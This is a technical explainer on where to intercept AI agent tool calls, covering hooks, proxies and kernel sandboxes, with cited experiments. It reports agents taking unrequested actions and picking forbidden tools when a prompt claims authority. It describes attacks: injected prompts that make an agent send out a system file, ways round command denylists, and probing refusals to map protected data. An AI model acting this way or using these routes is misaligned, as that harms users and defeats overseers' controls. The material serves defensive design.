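# Where to intercept an AI agent's actions: placing checks between decision and execution

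## The path from a proposed tool call to its effect

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the agent runtime. The runtime reads the text the model produces, runs the operation named in it and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and counts executing actions, keeping state and verifying results among its jobs.

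A coding agent fixing a bug may spend an hour reading and editing files, running commands and downloading packages without anyone approving each step. Some of those steps could delete data, leak a password or break a production system, so people who deploy agents put checks between the model's output and its effect. An interception point is any place where a check can inspect the action. There are several because a request passes through many layers of software before it has any effect.

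### One request, seven stages

Suppose a coding agent has edited a JavaScript project and the model generates a tool call to run the project's tests. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is a shell, and the argument is the command `npm test` (npm is a package manager for JavaScript). One of the tests contacts an outside service, so the tool call leads to a request to someone else's server.

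| Stage | What a check can read there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The task, the conversation, sometimes a stated reason | Everything about the result |
| Parsed call | Tool name, arguments, an identifier | The task, and usually the stated reason |
| Dispatch | The call, working directory, session, permission mode | Which code the command will start |
| Process | Program, argument list, parent process | The task, and what the program will do |
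| System calls | File path and access mode, new processes, network address and port | The task, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Network request | Destination, plus web address and contents if a proxy decrypts them | The task, and what the service will do |
| Remote effect | The credential, the record and the change to it | The agent, the task and the tool call |

The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it in *How tool use works*; it emits a request, and other code performs the operation. Refusing the request at this point therefore leaves nothing to undo. Model output also comes with more context than any later stage. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent loop in which the model may write out a thought before each call, but some providers hide that text and some agents skip it. A check that relies on the stated reason must also work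 for runs that contain none.

The runtime then parses the output. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three fields in the result: an identifier, the tool's name and an object with the arguments. Just before running the tool, the runtime can call a hook, which is code that runs at a fixed moment and can allow or deny the call. In the `npm test` example from Anthropic's *Hooks reference* for its coding agent Claude Code, the hook receives the command, a two-minute time limit, the working directory, the session identifier, the permission mode and a description, "Run test suite". The model supplies that description as one of the call's arguments, so anything that misled it about the command may also have misled it about the description. The hook also receives the location of the conversation transcript, where it could find the task. But the runtime writes that file in the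 background, so the most recent messages may be missing when the hook runs.

None of this shows what the tests will do. According to npm, the command runs whatever the project's package file lists under "test" and, by default, any scripts the project has set to run before and after it. The entry might be `node test.js`, and `test.js` might load forty other files. A check at dispatch can open the package file and read on from there, but it is then predicting a program's behaviour, since the call itself is `npm test` whether or not the tests are harmless.

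Once the runtime lets the command go, a shell starts npm, npm starts another shell, and that shell starts the test program. From here on, the evidence consists of processes and system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. A system call specifies the exact operation, such as opening a particular file for writing, but not the reason for it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has to reconstruct the link between these operations and the model's responses. It follows the tree of parent and child processes, matches file names and commands in a response against the arguments of later system calls, and treats events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response as likely consequences of it. The timing rule is a guess and will sometimes be wrong on a busy machine.

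For an outgoing connection, the kernel sees little more than an IP address and a port. The contents are normally encrypted, so a package download and the upload of a stolen key can look the same, as *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out. An egress proxy, a server through which all outgoing traffic must pass, can recover the web address and the contents if it can decrypt them. The remote service reads the full request and can tell which record will change. However, it typically identifies the caller only by a credential, often the user's own, and cannot tell that a valid deletion request came from a test run.

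### Purpose early, effect late

Checks early in the path have information about an action's purpose, while later checks have information about its effects. Zheng and colleagues call this difference the semantic gap. In their hypothetical example, a hidden instruction on a web page leads an agent that is refactoring code to plant a backdoor. A monitor inside the application records that a script ran successfully, and a monitor at the operating system level records that a shell wrote to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither looks alarming.

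Designers can narrow the gap by giving each check information from elsewhere on the path. A late check can receive the task and the tool call, and an early check can read the files the command is about to load. How far to trust this information depends on its source. The model's stated reason for a call deserves less trust than the task, which comes from the user, because the model may be what has gone wrong.

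### Four sources of harm

How much an early check misses depends on the source of the problem. Model error can occur without an attacker, as when the model misunderstands the task, invents a fact or does more than anyone asked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often agents take actions nobody requested. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the testers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. The agent had permission for all of those extra actions, so a list of permissions would not have blocked them. A check that compares the call with the task is more likely to catch them.

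Prompt injection happens when an agent reads data, such as a web page or a comment on a bug report, and the model follows text in it as if it were an instruction. The resulting call often visibly conflicts with the task, so an early check may catch it.

A malicious tool can do harm even when the model's request is reasonable, because it does what its description promises and something else besides. The risk grows as agents load tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Wang and colleagues' defence analyses the agent's run before each tool executes and cuts the success rate of injection attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark to 3%. They assume that tools behave as specified and exclude compromised ones, so this result doesn't measure protection against malicious tools.

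Poisoned code in the repository is even harder for an early check to catch. The tool call is an ordinary request to run the tests, and the shell and npm both work correctly. The harmful code is in the test script or in a package that the script loads. Unless somebody reads that code beforehand, no check before the process stage can distinguish the run from a harmless one.

An attacker can combine these sources, for instance by injecting an instruction to run a poisoned script with a routine-sounding name. Rashidi's separation of the model's decision from its execution is useful whatever the combination, because a well-behaved model can still set off a dangerous action if nothing constrains it, and a hijacked model has no effect if the execution layer blocks its actions.

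### Mediation, monitoring and the reference monitor

A check can refuse an action only if it decides before the action takes effect. Mediation holds an action until a check has decided, while monitoring observes the action and reacts afterwards. AgentSight is a monitor. In one test, Zheng and colleagues had an agent build a software project whose instructions led it to a page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 recorded events into 37, and a second language model correctly judged the sequence to be an attack, but by then the file had already been sent. The case is a single run without a false-alarm rate, but even a perfectly accurate monitor would react only after the action. A late alarm may be good enough for an unwanted edit that version control can reverse, but it cannot undo the leak of a key.

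A product can also display a check without waiting for the result. Rashidi describes a flaw, since patched, in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111. The program asked users whether they trusted a project but could run the project's code before they answered.

The standard for a check that does hold dates from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user or program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

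- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson added that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. He applied this to a Honeywell machine of the day, whose hardware confined each program to its own memory but stopped checking whenever the operating system acted on a program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because nobody could verify its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions.

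The same dilemma recurs with agents. A hook can inspect the command `npm test` before it runs, but it doesn't check what npm then does. Trusting everything npm starts would mean trusting the repository too.

Anderson's "always invoked" condition, also known as complete mediation, means that no action takes effect without passing the check. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it a general design principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. A check that is always invoked can still decide badly. If the judge is a language model, for example, nobody can analyse it completely, however well it scores. But the code that intercepts the action and enforces the judge's decision can be small and testable, which is a good reason to build it separately.

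### Three questions to ask of any placement

Anderson's requirements were for operating system designers. Anyone placing or evaluating a check on an agent can start with three simpler questions.

- Can an action go around the check?
- Which effects does the check not see?
- What can change after the check has decided?

Some tool calls never reach a dispatch hook in the deployer's own runtime. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the deployer's program receives the response. When a call does reach the hook, the hook can't detect effects such as the files the test script writes or the addresses it contacts. The hook may also read the package file and find nothing wrong, but the file could change before npm reads it again.

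That last gap is an instance of a flaw much older than agents, which security engineers call TOCTOU (time of check to time of use). The thing checked can change before it is used. Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* gives the classic case. A program runs with administrator rights but should write only to files that its user could write to anyway. It checks that the user may write to `/tmp/X`, then opens the file and writes. If someone removes the file after the check but before the program opens it, and makes the name `/tmp/X` refer to the system's password file, the program writes to the password file with administrator rights. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw. LinuxReviews' copy of the Linux manual page for the checking call warns that checking in this way before opening a file "creates a security hole" and advises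 against using the call at all.

Bishop and Dilger name two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit such a flaw. First, an operation must rely on something an earlier operation established, with an interval between the two called the attack window. Second, someone untrusted must be able to change what was established during that window. For a file path, the ability to alter any one directory along the path is enough, because the system looks up the name again each time.

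A repair can target either condition. The program can open the file once and use the resulting file descriptor for both the check and the write. The descriptor refers to the same file whatever happens to the name, but the file's contents can still change, which matters if the program is going to read them. Alternatively, the administrator can keep the file where untrusted users cannot alter any part of the path.

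The effect of `npm test` depends on the contents of the files it runs. The attack window opens when the hook makes its decision and lasts until npm has read the package file and the tests have loaded their last script. The attack also requires something that can change those files during the window. An attacker usually doesn't have to arrange this, because a coding agent needs write access to the repository to do its job. A second tool call running in parallel, or a background process left over from an earlier one, can rewrite the test script after the hook has approved the command. Studies of agents have found the same pattern with web pages. A faster hook shortens the window at only one end. To close it, the deployer has to run the tests from a copy that nothing else can write to, and the hook has to inspect that copy.

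## Checking the proposed call: output parsers, dispatch hooks and tool proxies

The earliest checks examine the proposed tool call before any process has started. A deployer can put one in the parser that receives the model's output, one in a dispatch hook that the runtime calls just before a tool runs, and one in a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tool servers. All three check roughly the same information, a tool name and its arguments, but they differ in which calls reach them and how easily the agent could tamper with them.

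### Reading a call out of the model's output

Commercial providers usually extract the tool call from the model's text on their side and return it in a separate field. Software for running models locally does this less consistently. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) counted how often agents deleted files because of a forged instruction. Some local software left the field empty, so Leong also counted calls that appeared in the text in a format a runtime would execute. Leong did not count bare mentions of the tool's name, because a model may name a tool while refusing to use it.

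A check has to recognize exactly the same tool calls as the runtime. If the runtime also accepts calls written in the model's text and the check reads only the structured field, some calls run unchecked. A check that reacts to every mention of a dangerous tool blocks messages in which the model refuses to use it.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) patches the provider's client library inside the running agent, so that each tool call in a response is held at a separate gateway. The gateway compares all the text in the call's arguments with 22 patterns for known attacks, then applies the deployer's policies and returns allow, block or pending. A pending call stops the whole agent for up to five minutes while a person decides. In tests, the gateway blocked all 48 attacks in the authors' own collection, but these came from documented techniques, so the result is little evidence of how well it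 would block new ones. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The gateway also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries with a legitimate "or" in their conditions.

Many providers can also stream a response, sending it in fragments while the model is still generating. The check has to hold back a tool call until it is complete, because the first half of a delete command may name a temporary folder and the second half may add the user's documents. Ordinary text can pass straight through to the user. Claude Code has a hook that runs on text as it streams, but it can change only what appears on the screen. It can hide a password from the user, for instance, but the transcript and the model's context keep the original. A message that consists only of tool calls does not trigger this hook. The hook that can refuse a call runs once the arguments are complete.

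A complete call can still be too large or too deeply nested to read in full. Yuan and colleagues' gateway follows nested arguments to a depth of 32 and stops after 10,000 pieces of text. If anything remains unread, it treats the call as suspicious, because a check that approved calls it had only partly read would be easy to get around. In their tests, the gateway found attack text at depths 9 and 20, and flagged a call with text at depth 50 because it could not read that far.

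### When the check and the runtime parse differently

Two programs can read different values from the same complete call. JSON, the text format most tool calls use, doesn't specify how to handle an object that contains the same field twice. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so a check could approve one value while the runtime uses the other.

File paths cause the same trouble because different paths can refer to the same file. Claude Code expands relative paths and the home directory shorthand before it calls a hook on its file tools, so the hook always receives the full path. On Windows, however, that path contains backslashes. A hook that looks for `/src/` won't find a match and won't block the call, so Anthropic advises converting the separators first.

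Uniform spelling is still not enough if the path contains a symbolic link, which is a file-system entry that redirects to another location. Leong put a separate monitor behind the model and recorded 83 attempts to delete files outside the folder that the agent had permission to change. The monitor stopped all of them, including 34 that used symbolic links and would have passed a check that compared only the text of the paths. To catch these, the monitor has to look up where the path leads in the file system, and the result is valid only until somebody changes the link.

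Parsing the call only once fixes this whole class of problems. The runtime parses the call, resolves what it can, and gives the resulting object to both the check and the tool. A gateway in a separate program can't share the runtime's parser, but it can forward its own parsed version of the call instead of the original text. In both designs, the check should refuse ambiguous input, such as a call with a repeated field.

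### Tools that run on the provider's servers

A local hook cannot block hosted tools, such as the web search and code execution that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the client they patch. A gateway that inspects only responses could only monitor a hosted tool.

The deployer does control the request. A hosted tool is generally available to the model only if the request switches it on, so a gateway in front of the provider's API can remove the tool from outgoing requests, or permit hosted search only for agents that handle no confidential data. But these decisions apply to the whole request, so once search is on, the deployer can't approve or refuse each search.

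A tool's name doesn't indicate where it runs. Claude Code's own web search tool triggers its pre-tool hook, but a program that calls Anthropic's API directly and turns on the hosted search can't check a search before it runs. Anyone auditing an agent needs to find out where each of its tools runs.

### The hook just before a tool runs

In Anthropic's worked example of a pre-tool hook in Claude Code, the model requests a shell command that deletes a build folder. The runtime checks whether the tool's name matches the one the deployer registered the hook for, and whether the command matches a pattern, if the deployer set one. If so, it passes the call to the deployer's script. The script detects a forced recursive deletion and returns "deny" with a reason. The runtime drops the call and gives the reason to the model, which can then try something else or explain the refusal to the user.

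The script could also have returned "allow", "ask" or "defer". "Ask" prompts the user to approve the call, and "defer" pauses an unattended run so that the program that started it can collect an answer and resume the run later. If the script returns no decision, Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules to the call. Several hooks can check the same call in parallel, and Claude Code follows the strictest decision, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. A hook can also be a web service, an MCP tool or a prompt to another language model.

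Other products use the same words with different effects. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud services, runs its hooks one after another, and the first "deny" or "ask" ends the chain. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, a hook that returns an explicit "allow" also overrides the tool access policies, even one that denies the tool everywhere, while one that lets the call through without an explicit "allow" leaves them in force. The product also distinguishes a firm denial from a soft rejection, which a later hook can turn into a question for the user. A hook set only on a parent agent in Azure SRE Agent can stop the launch of a child agent but does not run on the child's own calls, whereas in Claude Code, hooks from the settings files also run for subagents. A policy copied from one product to the other could therefore permit actions its author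 meant to forbid.

Both examples put the policy inside a script. Prempti, an experimental open-source project from May 2026, moves it into Falco, a separate rule engine that administrators already use to detect suspicious behaviour on servers and in containers. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Falco, when Claude Code's hook fires, a small interceptor sends the tool name, command, file path and working directory to Falco over a local connection. Falco compares them with its rules. The interceptor returns the verdict, and if it is "deny", the model receives an explanation it can pass on to the user.

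Prempti's default rules block access to folders that hold keys and cloud credentials, and they require the user's approval before the agent accesses files outside the project. Another rule blocks commands that feed content straight into a shell. Prempti can enforce these verdicts or only log them, in which case it doesn't stop any calls. CNCF recommends only logging for the first few sessions, so that the deployer can adjust the rules to the agent's normal behavior.

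Separating the rules from the hook makes them easier to review, but it gives Prempti no more information. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Falco's rules receive the compiler command and the new program's name, but not what the program does. Falco's *Introducing Prempti* adds that a determined agent could bypass the hook by finding a path it does not cover.

It also matters who can change the check. Prempti is easy to install because it needs no administrator rights, but it keeps custom rules in the user's home directory, where a script started by the agent could rewrite them unless something else protects the files. In Claude Code, an administrator can install hooks that user and project settings cannot switch off, but the program that a hook runs needs protection too. Anthropic's example script is in the project folder, which a coding agent usually has permission to edit. By Anderson's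 standard, neither arrangement is tamper-proof unless the agent is unable to change the rules and scripts. A check can also fail without tampering. By default, for example, Claude Code usually lets a call proceed if its hook crashes.

### What a command string leaves open

Even a reliable hook has to check a shell command by its text, which does not determine what the command will do. After the check, the shell replaces variables with their values, wildcards with file names and nested commands with their output. A command to delete everything in `$BUILD_DIR/` looks harmless, but if the variable is empty, which can happen without any attack on the agent, the command targets the root of the file system.

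A program name can also refer to different programs. When a command starts with `npm`, the shell searches a list of directories and runs the first program with that name, unless an alias or a shell function takes precedence. In Claude Code, a hook that runs at the start of a session can write environment settings to a file, which the runtime executes as shell code before each Bash command. The pre-tool hook for a test run receives `npm test`, but the shell runs the settings file first, so anyone who can alter that file can change what every later command does.

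As the test run showed, a command's effect also depends on the contents of any script it starts. With an MCP tool, the code may not even be on the same machine. The check receives a tool name and arguments. If the call is to look up an address, the server may also keep a copy of the address or send it elsewhere. A Microsoft toolkit scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, but the scan cannot reveal what the server's code does with a call. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) adds a fingerprint of each tool's input format. The check records the fingerprint on first use and refuses later calls if the format has changed. This does not detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same format.

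This makes denylists, which name forbidden commands and let everything else through, unreliable. Microsoft's hook documentation includes one with patterns for a few dangerous commands, and warns that it is "not a security boundary". An agent could bypass it by writing the same options separately, using an alias, or making an equivalent call through another tool. Of 1,709 command denylists in Rashidi's survey, 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Microsoft recommends such a list for catching honest mistakes and relies on tool access policies for rules that must hold. Anthropic likewise says that the command patterns that determine whether a hook runs are best-effort, and directs deployers to its permission system for firm rules.

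A stronger fix is to limit what the agent can request. An agent that only needs to run tests can have a tool for running tests, with no free-text command. The runtime then starts a fixed program by its full path, passes the arguments directly without a shell, and supplies a clean environment. This removes the uncertainty about expansion and search paths. But narrow tools are less flexible, and an agent that debugs unfamiliar software often needs commands that nobody foresaw. The test files can also still contain any code, so the running process needs its own check.

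### A proxy between the agent and its tool servers

An MCP client first requests a server's list of tools. The model chooses a tool based on the names and descriptions, the client sends the call, and the server executes it. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step for evaluating a policy before execution. A proxy adds this step by acting as a tool server to the agent and a client to the real servers, which lets it edit the list of tools, refuse calls and inspect results.

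The proxy is a separate process, so the agent can't change the proxy's rules by editing the project or its own configuration, provided the operating system keeps the two processes apart. Several agents can share one policy. The proxy's code can also be short enough for a person to read in full. Chinaei's prototype has about 910 lines of Python, although its users must also trust the Python interpreter and the libraries underneath.

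Chinaei counts complete mediation among the prototype's properties because the proxy is the only route between the model and the tool servers. In a coding agent, the proxy is rarely the model's only route to its tools. Claude Code has built-in tools for running shell commands, reading and editing files, and fetching web pages. The runtime executes these itself without sending an MCP message, so a proxy never receives a command like `npm test`. If the proxy refuses a database query, the agent may be able to run the same query through a command-line program, as long as the shell has network access and a working password.

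The deployer can close that route by switching off the built-in tools. If the agent needs them, the proxy can hold the only copy of the database password, so that a shell command can't use it to log in. Claude Code passes both MCP calls and built-in tool calls to dispatch hooks. Claude Code identifies each MCP tool by a name that includes the server's name, but Anthropic advises hook authors to base trust on a separate field that records where the server's definition came from. One reason to run both a hook and a proxy is that the hook covers more calls, while the proxy is harder to tamper with.

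Neither helps much when the harm comes from a combination of calls. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be allowed, but emailing the file's contents to a stranger is not. Microsoft's toolkit evaluates calls one at a time and, as of April 2026, did not connect them.

### An experiment on filtering the tool list

A proxy can refuse a forbidden call, or it can leave the forbidden tool off the list it gives the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this kind of filtering with instructions to the model. The test used 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and analytics. Each agent had a role that covered one area, and each of 200 hand-written tasks pushed it towards a tool from another area. Some tasks asked for the forbidden operation outright, some only implied it, and others claimed special authority or began with a harmless request. Without filtering,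 the model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from.

Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools from both areas and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that named the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model received the list. The table gives the share of tasks on which the model chose a forbidden tool.

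| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | List filtered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Only the allowlist column tests control by prompt. In the no-guidance condition, nobody told the models which tools were off limits, so those figures show how often a forbidden tool looked like the best fit for the task, which Uppala had designed the tasks to achieve. Uppala's abstract wrongly presents the no-guidance figures as what happens even when models are instructed to leave the tools alone, and *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) mistakenly cites them as rates under prompt-only control.

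Even with an explicit list of permitted tools, Qwen chose a forbidden one on more than a third of the tasks, and every model did so at least once. Claude Haiku was most vulnerable to claims of authority, choosing a forbidden tool on 22% of those tasks despite the list. Microsoft found a comparable weakness in a smaller internal test, with a violation rate of 26.67% when only prompt instructions restrained the agent.

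Two features of the experiment limit how far the percentages apply to deployed agents. Uppala required the models to call a tool on every task, so a model that would have declined or asked a question had to pick one anyway, which probably raised the rates. All three models are also small and far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and Uppala accepts that other models may produce different rates.

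The zero would have been the same for any model, because the experiment counted choices of forbidden tools and the filtered list contained none. This is a sound argument for filtering, but it does not measure how well the proxy resists an attacker. A model can still produce the name of a tool that was never on its list, either by inventing it or by copying it from injected text. Uppala's proxy therefore checks permission again when a call arrives. Its security depends on this second check, because filtering alone would only make forbidden calls less likely.

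The guarantee also depends on Uppala's assumptions that the system issuing agents' identities is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. The proxy does not protect against a malicious tool description or against an agent that hands its task to another agent with wider permissions.

The zero also doesn't show that an agent uses its permitted tools well. In a follow-up, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With the filtered list, Claude Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases and Qwen in 86%, but Llama in only 29%. In most cases, Llama called a permitted tool that could not do the job. Compared with the allowlist prompt, the filter raised Llama's success rate on ordinary tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, and Uppala attributes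 the differences to the change in the tools offered.

Lee and Lee show that filtering an agent's tool list does little to protect the data that passes through the tools. They study companies that exchange trade documents under contracts, some of which require certain fields to be hidden from an AI agent. In their adversarial trials, protected data leaked in 56 of 219 cases with instructions alone and in 54 of 219 with a filtered tool list. The filter made little difference because it controls which tools the model can find, while the contract restricts which values may pass through them. In a separate test, Lee and Lee turned the contract's terms into a rule that the software applied to each call and its result. Protected fields reached the model in 0 of 105 cases, compared with 105 of 105 with instructions only. But the rule identified protected data by field name, and it failed in all seven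 cases where the sensitive value appeared elsewhere, such as in a free-text comment.

Leong's file-deletion experiments had a similar result. The external monitor let no agent delete a file outside its permitted folder in 1,350 sandbox trials, which Leong describes as a test that the code works as written, not an estimate of its resistance to attack. But when a party with valid permission asked for deletions inside the folder, the agent carried them out in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor could verify that the permission was genuine, but not that anybody wanted those files deleted.

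### What a refusal gives away

When a check refuses a call, the refusal it returns to the model can itself reveal information. Chinaei describes an agent that has read injected text and tries to open an employee's salary record. The check denies the request, so no salary data reaches the model, but the refusal may reveal that the record exists and is confidential. The agent can then put this into an email, using a tool it is allowed to use. A defence that tracks data from protected files won't flag the email, because nothing in it came from a file.

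Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering. A single refusal usually reveals little, but a series of attempts can show which files or accounts exist and which are protected. The agent might also pass the result through a harmless tool, such as a calculator that turns "refused" into a number, which makes the link to the original request harder to spot.

Chinaei's proposed defence records refusals in the history that later decisions depend on. The check keeps a graph of the session, in which tool calls and returned data are nodes and arrows show which data went into which call. A denied call becomes a node too. Since nobody can observe how the denial influenced the model, the check treats the next tool call as influenced by the denial and draws an arrow from the denial to that call. The check refuses any call that can be reached from a denial along such an arrow.

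In a scripted test, the method blocked the message that followed a refused file read, while an otherwise identical check without the graph let it through. This was one of three attack scenarios, each built around a capability that only the graph version had, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would interrupt legitimate work. Chinaei accepts that the rule will stop harmless calls that happen to follow a denial. Taken literally, the published algorithm also treats the refusal of the second call as a new denial, which then taints the third, so one mistyped path could block an agent for the rest of its session. Chinaei suggests refining the rule with adjustable time windows, and a deployer could also limit it to calls that send data outside.

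Simpler measures reduce the leak at its source. A check can give the same answer whether a record is protected or doesn't exist, and write the true reason to a log that the agent cannot read. It can also limit how many refusals an agent can receive, which makes systematic probing impractical. Yuan and colleagues' system, for example, can withdraw an agent's access after repeated violations.

Microsoft recommends always giving a reason for a refusal, because an agent that doesn't know why a call failed cannot correct it. A check can do this without revealing information about the protected resource if the reason concerns only the agent's task. For example, it can return "Use the reporting tool for payroll questions" for every payroll request, whether or not the record exists.

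## Checking system calls inside the sandbox

A program can compute in its own memory without the operating system kernel, but it needs the kernel to delete a file, start another program or contact a server. A check at the kernel boundary therefore examines the operation itself, regardless of what the tool call contained. The check also covers operations by generated scripts and child processes, which *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes may be missing from the agent's own log.

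In *AgentSentinel*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this system-level view improves defence against attacks. Their defence uses a language model to judge sensitive operations, given the task and a record of the processes, files and connections behind each tool call. Across four models, it succeeded in an average of 79.6% of their 60 attack scenarios. When they removed the system record, leaving only the conversation and the tool calls, the figure fell to 29.2%. In one scenario, the agent used an unfamiliar program to view a file, but the program executed the file instead. This was visible from the new process but not from the command.

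### How the kernel holds a request

On Linux, a common mechanism is seccomp, which attaches a small filter program to a process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the kernel runs the filter on each system call before executing it. Depending on the filter's return value, the kernel executes the call, returns an error, kills the process, or passes the call to a separate supervisor program and waits for its response. If no supervisor is attached, the call fails. Child processes inherit the filter, so it covers the shell, npm and the test program.

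The filter receives only the system call's number and the raw values of its arguments. For a file operation, one of those values is usually the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read what is stored there. It can block a whole type of call, but it can't distinguish opening a source file from opening a private key. A supervisor can read the path from the program's memory, but the program may change that memory before the call runs, which is another TOCTOU problem. "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", according to the documentation, which describes it as a tool for building one.

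A deployer can leave gaps when setting up the filter. Some processors support several conventions for making system calls, and the same call number can mean different operations under different conventions, so the filter must check which one the program is using. If a policy takes effect only after a process has started, untrusted code runs unchecked until then. *ContractWarden* (2026) prevents this by holding the new process until the policy is in place. The deployer also has to translate rules such as "may read this folder" into system calls, and any call the translation leaves out is a way around the rule. *ClawLess* (2026) notes that one permission can correspond to several different calls, and that the permission a call needs can depend on its arguments.

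### One policy for every task

The simplest policy is a fixed one that the deployer writes before the agent starts. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands works this way. Once a user turns it on, commands can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, read almost the entire computer, and connect only to approved domains. The operating system applies these restrictions to the running process and its children, so the limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it.

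Under the default settings, a poisoned test script could not change a startup file in the user's home directory. It could still read a private key there or delete the project's source code. The deployer can block reads of credential files but has to list them, because the sandbox has no built-in list. Some files inside the project have built-in protection, including Claude Code's settings, its hooks folder and git's hooks. A shell command therefore can't weaken the dispatch check by rewriting a hook script in Claude Code's hooks folder.

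Claude Code's file and web tools, local MCP servers and the hooks all run outside this sandbox. To contain them, Anthropic suggests running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine. Commands can also run outside the sandbox without an attack. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing, and the model may ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. An administrator can turn off both behaviours, and should if the sandbox serves as a security control.

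A harder problem is that the same operation can be right for one task and wrong for another, and a fixed policy has to permit it for both or for neither. Joos and Pradel give the example of adding a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. An agent needs to do this if the user asked it to add a folder to the shell's search path. If the task is to update a README file, the same write is unnecessary and could plant a command that runs every time the user opens a terminal.

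In *Sandlock* (2026), the kernel enforces fixed rules, and a supervisor makes the decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as withdrawing network access once setup ends and untrusted code starts. The supervisor is ordinary code that follows a policy. AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel, November 2026) instead gives the difficult decisions to a language model.

### How AgentBouncer decides

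When a tool starts, the agent runtime sends AgentBouncer the tool call, the tool's description and the explanation the model wrote alongside the call. AgentBouncer already has the user's task. The tool runs in a container separate from both AgentBouncer and the agent, so the tool can't alter the check. A seccomp filter pauses every system call that involves files, program execution, the network or other processes, and passes it to AgentBouncer.

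AgentBouncer reduces each call to three items: an operation, a resource and an access mode. Opening `/dev/null` for writing becomes "open, `/dev/null`, write". The access mode applies only to files and is either read or write, which removes differences between system calls that don't matter for the decision. Web requests arrive in the same form through an egress proxy. AgentBouncer then looks for an answer in four places, in this order:

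1. **Exact cache.** If the model has already decided the same request during this run, that decision stands.
2. **Preset profile.** A list of 60 patterns allows routine requests, such as running system programs, reading shared libraries and stopping a tool's own processes.
3. **Promotion cache.** When the model allows a request, it can extend the permission to everything below a parent folder. If a test run creates a file in its own temporary folder, for example, the model can allow the rest of that folder too.
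4. **Language model.** Joos and Pradel call the model in this role the arbiter. It decides whatever remains.

The profile can also contain denials, which override its permissions. Joos and Pradel included none in their experiments, because listing known attack targets would have tailored the defence to their own test.

The arbiter checks whether the request is safe and whether it is necessary for the task and the current tool call. It denies unsafe requests no matter how necessary they appear, and allows safe requests that are clearly necessary. The weaker the case that a request is necessary, the more clearly safe it must be. A coding agent often tries things that may turn out not to help, so the arbiter allows a clearly harmless request, such as creating a scratch file, even if its purpose is unclear.

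In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, the agent has a tool called `validate_patch`, which correctly checks that a code change is well formed but then silently tries to delete `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. The tool's request to write to `/dev/null` matches the profile, so it goes ahead. The deletion matches nothing in the caches or the profile, so it goes to the arbiter, which denies it as harmful and unrelated to the tool call. The tool receives an ordinary permission error, and the agent finishes its task. AgentBouncer also adds a note about the denial to the tool's output, so that the model can avoid the tool afterwards.

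### The test against 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel built their attacks from RedCode-Exec, a public collection of harmful code. They used 17 categories with five variations each, which gave 85 attack goals, such as stealing data, altering system files or giving an outsider remote control. They paired each goal with a real bug-fixing task from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and delivered it by four routes:

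- **Prompt injection:** the task description contains an added instruction to run a harmful command.
- **Malicious tool:** an extra tool does what it advertises and also carries out the attack.
- **Poisoned environment:** a harmful script is already on the machine, and the task description presents it as a required check.
- **Poisoned repository:** the attack starts when the agent runs the project's tests or imports its code.

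This gave 340 attacks, and the 85 tasks without an attack served as a control. An attack counted as successful if its effect occurred, for example if a file changed or the attacker's server received a request. A task counted as solved if the agent's code change passed tests the agent had not seen.

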